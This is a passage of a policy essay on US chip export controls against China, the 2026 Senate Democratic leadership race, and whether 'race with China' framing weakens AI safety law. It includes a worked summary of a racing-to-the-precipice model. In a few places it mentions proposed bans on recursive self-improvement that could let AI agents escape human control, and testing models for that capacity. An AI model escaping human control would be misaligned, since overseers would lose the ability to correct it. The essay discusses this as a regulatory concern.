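Nvidia and the industry groups say that controls shut American companies out of markets and let foreign competitors take the lead. They argue that Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on better chips. This is a serious objection to a ban on chip sales alone, but the MATCH Act partly answers it, because Huawei would have trouble filling the gap without foreign machines. The lost sales are also smaller than the lobbying might suggest. Roll Call reported that Nvidia earned less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China in the second quarter of 2026. By Faisal's account, it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, but it has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

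Nvidia also says the Chinese military has not bought its chips. It is hard to see how the company could be sure, since Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers take computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, made a different complaint about the tracking bill in a September letter to congressional leaders. It argued that foreign buyers would think American products "cannot be trusted", and that even the impression of more government control would do harm. A foreign government may well hesitate to fill its data centres with chips that report their location to Washington. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to install software that can track its processors for American audits, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is commercially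 intolerable. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying against the bills, and much of the safety community also supports chip controls.

The White House replied to Schumer that its controls were the "most rigorous" in modern history and that Democrats had done nothing while President Biden let critical technology go abroad. Biden did allow Nvidia to sell certain chips in China, and Trump's officials have tried to stop the smuggling of Blackwell chips through other countries. But the H200 is more powerful than any chip Biden let Nvidia sell there. Schumer also complained that Trump had bargained with the controls, which being strict about smuggling does not address.

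The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. The sponsors reply that the bill puts diplomacy first. The waiver and the softer terms on servicing do give the Dutch some flexibility, but the bill is still an ultimatum to an ally. It also gives ASML a reason to replace American parts where it can, which would slowly weaken the rule the threat depends on.

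China's embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The bill is meant to disrupt China's chip industry, so the warning is unlikely to sway Schumer. It has more force for other countries, because the equipment ban covers tools for making older chips as well as advanced ones, and cars and household appliances everywhere use the older chips.

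### The contest to lead the Senate Democrats

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland then challenged Schumer for the leadership and made AI a central issue. More than half of voters had told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. At a news conference on 19 November, Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and for companies to be liable for harm their products cause. He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks, as Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*.

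John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates the same day. He had just set out a position close to Schumer's. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, summarised it as racing China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. In the letter, published by Hickenlooper's Senate office (2026), he asked for a "day-one plan" that would include independent evaluation of AI systems, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies to account. He also asked the next leader to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control.

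In his reply, Van Hollen promised to move bills that would require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make developers liable. He supported prohibiting recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control, and he proposed a joint committee. Like Schumer, he wanted stronger export controls, so the two candidates hardly differed on chips. They differed more on diplomacy, since Van Hollen had pressed the White House to negotiate tougher guardrails with China.

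In *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, Giella (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson said they would produce "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping America "at the forefront of innovation". The statement did not commit Schumer to independent testing, liability or limits on AI self-improvement.

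On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer by secret ballot. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reports that twelve voted for Van Hollen. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reports that Schumer's allies had campaigned on the midterm victories and his experience of dealing with Trump. The vote should therefore not be treated as a judgement on AI policy. In January he will become majority leader again. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold 56 seats at most, so Schumer will need at least four Republicans to pass most bills.

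## Does talk of a race with China weaken safety regulation?

Republican leaders often cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could police themselves and that Congress could not halt development, "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

Critics of race framing think it weakens safety regulation even when the speaker also wants rules. To a legislator who thinks of AI as a race, a month of safety testing looks like a month's advantage for China, and nobody sees the disaster that the testing prevented. Companies that would have opposed the rules anyway can now give a patriotic reason. And a president who has promised to beat China will find it harder to make a deal with it.

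### The critics of race framing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in both governments and companies. Vice President Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI, in comments on the White House's AI plan, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

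Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, if rules slow companies down badly, and if speed protects the country better than oversight does. He has good evidence against the first condition, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He is less convincing when he says that good rules often speed up innovation. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but BYD is Chinese, so the example will not reassure a senator worried about China.

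In 2018 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by discouraging open discussion of safety and by provoking a real one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites their paper alongside Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will lead the world. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race to AGI "the most dangerous fiction" and argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build it. His point about the government is fair, but DeepSeek and other Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI.

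Schumer's critics mostly focused on issues other than the race with China. When he and his colleagues published their roadmap in 2024, the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the power of technology companies, replied that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. With allied groups, it published a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, which objected to the industry's influence on the senators. A year earlier, AI Now had accused companies and officials in general of using the idea of an arms race with China to fend off regulation.

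Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that much of the safety community reads, reviewed the roadmap in detail and found the senators trying throughout to have both the benefits of AI and protection from its risks. This describes Schumer better than Abiri's phrase does, because Schumer never asked Congress to sacrifice safety rules to win. He can more fairly be criticized for the roadmap's priorities, since he and his colleagues treated research funding as an emergency while leaving mandatory testing for committees to study.

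### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of why a race might make developers careless. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

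Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The result follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can catch up only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ.
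2. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the rival, because that is the chance that its AI works.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival.
4. The rival therefore has no reason to cut corners so long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as much safety as it can without tempting the rival, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
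|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Critics of race framing can point out that if hostile talk doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1 and the lead stays at 0.2, the model's chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Supporters of chip controls can reply that doubling the lead to 0.4 brings the chance back down to 60 per cent. But a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the risk unchanged. Whether chip controls help therefore depends partly on how much they antagonise China, which cannot be worked out from the model.

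Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67 per cent if everybody knows everyone's. This complicates the argument Hannas and Chang made to the Senate in 2023, that better intelligence on Chinese AI would help America avoid running faster than it needed to. In the model, this holds if the intelligence shows a large lead. But close races are more common than lopsided ones, and a leader who learns that its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions.

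The model is highly simplified, with one race, one winner, teams whose capability is fixed from the start, and no government making rules. Nobody can say whether America's real lead corresponds to 0.2 or 0.4 in the model.

The model's most important limit for Schumer's argument is that Δ measures the gap between the top two teams, which in 2026 are both American. Even with a longer lead over China, OpenAI would still need to keep up with Anthropic, so Schumer's 2023 argument for rules that bind every company still applies. On this reading, the model supports Schumer's position of combining chip controls with rules at home much more than it supports chip controls alone.

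David Feith, a former National Security Council official, takes the opposite view of domestic rules. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said that strict chip controls were consistent with "light-touch" regulation at home. He is right as a matter of law, and his testimony also shows that a senator can accept everything Schumer says about chips and still vote against Schumer's guardrails.

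### Rejecting the race

Some critics want America to stop treating AI as a race. Abiri writes that "the only way to win this game is not to play." Mohammed Hosseini and Laura Caroli recommend that the United States promote regulation at home and abroad instead, in a 2026 article cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). One objection is that American restraint would not make anyone else hold back. Abiri answers that dangerous capabilities spread so quickly that racing ahead would mostly put them in an adversary's hands sooner.

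Many safety organisations make their case without arguing about the race. On 16 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and others wrote to Schumer and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts. The signers wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, and wanted Congress to let states go further. This was considerably more than Schumer had asked for two days earlier, when he requested a briefing.

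China's own rules also weaken the claim that testing would make the United States lose the race. Chinese companies have to register public chatbots with the government and put them through a security assessment before release, and they have narrowed the gap with American companies under these rules. But the assessments mostly deal with political content, so they provide little evidence of how much it would slow companies down to test whether a model could escape human control.

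### Using chip controls to buy time

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts the rivalry and argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*, he has urged legislators to cut off exports of advanced chips to China and to pass a law requiring AI companies to be more open. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said after meeting him that Amodei believed any federal override of state AI laws had to come with something to follow it.

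How much time the United States can take depends on its lead, which is very large in chips. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

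The lead in models is much shorter, with the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the field of open-weight models (those anyone can download) in early December.

Feith's testimony helps explain why such a large advantage in chips has not produced a longer lead in models:

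- Smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, by the middle estimate he cites. That was about a third of China's computing power.
- Chinese companies can rent time on advanced chips in other countries.
- They can also question an American model systematically and train their own on its answers, a method known as distillation.

Chip controls can deal with the first two, though not with distillation. For now, a lead of some months leaves room for a safety test that takes weeks, but not for a year-long pause unless China pauses as well.

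The best objection to Amodei's plan is that it does not require anyone to use the time gained from a lead over China to work on safety. A company well ahead of its Chinese rivals can use that time to build a stronger model instead. Amodei wants a transparency law, which would let outsiders see what companies do, but such a law does not by itself require companies to do anything differently.

### Making a deal with China

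On 23 September 2026, the day before the summit with Xi, Van Hollen and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate with China on AI safety. They wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical checks that both sides complied. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). IANS names five of the signers, and Schumer is not among them. The agency treats his demands about chips as a separate approach.

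The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* contains a version of the rule-setting argument Schumer made in 2023. The senators wrote that what the United States and China agreed "will serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide." But they wanted the two countries to write the rules together, which is a more plausible way to set world standards because nearly all the leading models come from one or the other.

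The senators also said that talks should not hold up safeguards at home. This matters because insisting that China go first would be as good an excuse for delay as warning that China will win the race.

The usual objection is that China would cheat. The senators pointed to the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included ways of checking compliance. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because inspectors could count missiles, whereas a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or a harmless one. Keeping track of chips would help, so the technology that Schumer's allies want for export controls could also help verify a treaty.

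Some people who favour tough chip controls are open to a deal with China. Jim Banks, who champions the AI OVERWATCH Act, raised the danger of cheating in a May letter (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), but thought "reciprocal action" might be worth discussing with Beijing. After Trump visited Beijing that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks would focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Semafor found opinion divided within both parties, with some sceptics expecting a dialogue to backfire.

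At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). So describing AI as a race did not prevent the two governments from talking. But the channel falls far short of the agreement the senators wanted, and it does not limit what either country may build.

### The fight over state AI laws

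In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Abiri recounts that supporters warned America would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium. Ted Cruz took up the proposal in the Senate. He chaired the Commerce Committee and had just held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Schumer and every other Democrat in favor. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, led the effort. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters gave in once a compromise with Blackburn had collapsed. Even so, senators who cared about children's safety, musicians' rights or the powers of their own states did not let the argument about China override those concerns.

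Trump then used an executive order to pursue what Congress had refused to enact. In December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. He said the order was needed to win a race with America's adversaries. But Trump already opposed regulation, so the order is weak evidence that talk of a race changes anyone's mind.

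### What would show that the framing was to blame?

By September 2026 a federal AI safety law faced several obstacles that had nothing to do with China. Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited a crowded calendar. The most far-reaching bipartisan bill, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in the House, then included a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, which reduced its support among safety advocates and some Democrats. Competition with China also had little to do with the earlier failure of bills on privacy and elections.

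Politicians who believe in the race may still support regulation. Thune told reporters that America was "in a race with China" and also that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand, New York's other senator, and four Democratic colleagues argued for steadier federal oversight, saying that erratic policy would drive customers towards foreign models, including Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown, thought this argument overlooked much of what makes Chinese models attractive.

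Still, a comparison with the chip bills suggests that the race framing has some effect. Much of the industry lobbied against those bills, and the White House opposed some of them. But legislators could present a vote for them as a vote against China, and the bills won broad support in both parties. Bills to regulate frontier models faced similar opponents without that advantage, and none came as close to passing. The comparison is imperfect because chip controls fall mainly on Nvidia and a few other suppliers, and an agency already exists to enforce them, while a safety law would bind every leading developer and need a new system of enforcement.

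Better evidence would come from legislators who stopped supporting a testing requirement and cited China as the reason, even though their party's position and the lobbying had not changed. Researchers could also show legislative staff the same bill with and without a warning about China and compare their support. If the warning made no difference, the critics would need another explanation for weak safety regulation. If it reduced support, that would help explain why lobbyists use it, and lobbying and race framing would not be rival explanations.
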